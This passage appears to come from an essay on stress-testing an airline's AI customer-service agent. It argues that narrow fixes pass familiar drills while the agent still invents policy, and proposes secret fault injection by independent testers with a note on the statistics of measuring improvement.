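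A more practical objection is that teams learn to pass familiar drills. Suppose the airline tests an empty document search every month. Its engineers add a rule that transfers the customer to staff whenever the search returns nothing, and the agent passes from then on. Then a search returns a single passage about pets, so the rule doesn't apply and the agent invents a refund deadline. The monthly score had risen to 100%, but the agent would still answer without the relevant policy.

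Stress alone doesn't improve a model whose weights stay fixed. Improvement comes from the repairs people make, and a team can repair the general weakness or only the case in the test. Netflix's experience suggests that repeated stress can lead to general repairs, since its engineers came to design every service to survive the loss of a server. But losing a server is fairly similar each time, while a language model can go wrong in many more ways.

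The airline can find out which kind of repair it is making by keeping some faults secret from the engineers who build the agent. Each quarter, independent testers inject 20 new faults and record how many the agent handles at the first attempt. Repeating old faults shows whether past repairs still work, while the first-attempt score shows whether the system is getting better at handling unfamiliar faults. With 20 faults a quarter, a fall from nine failures to five would occur by chance about one time in five even if nothing had improved, so the airline would need several quarters of results to tell whether the system was getting better.
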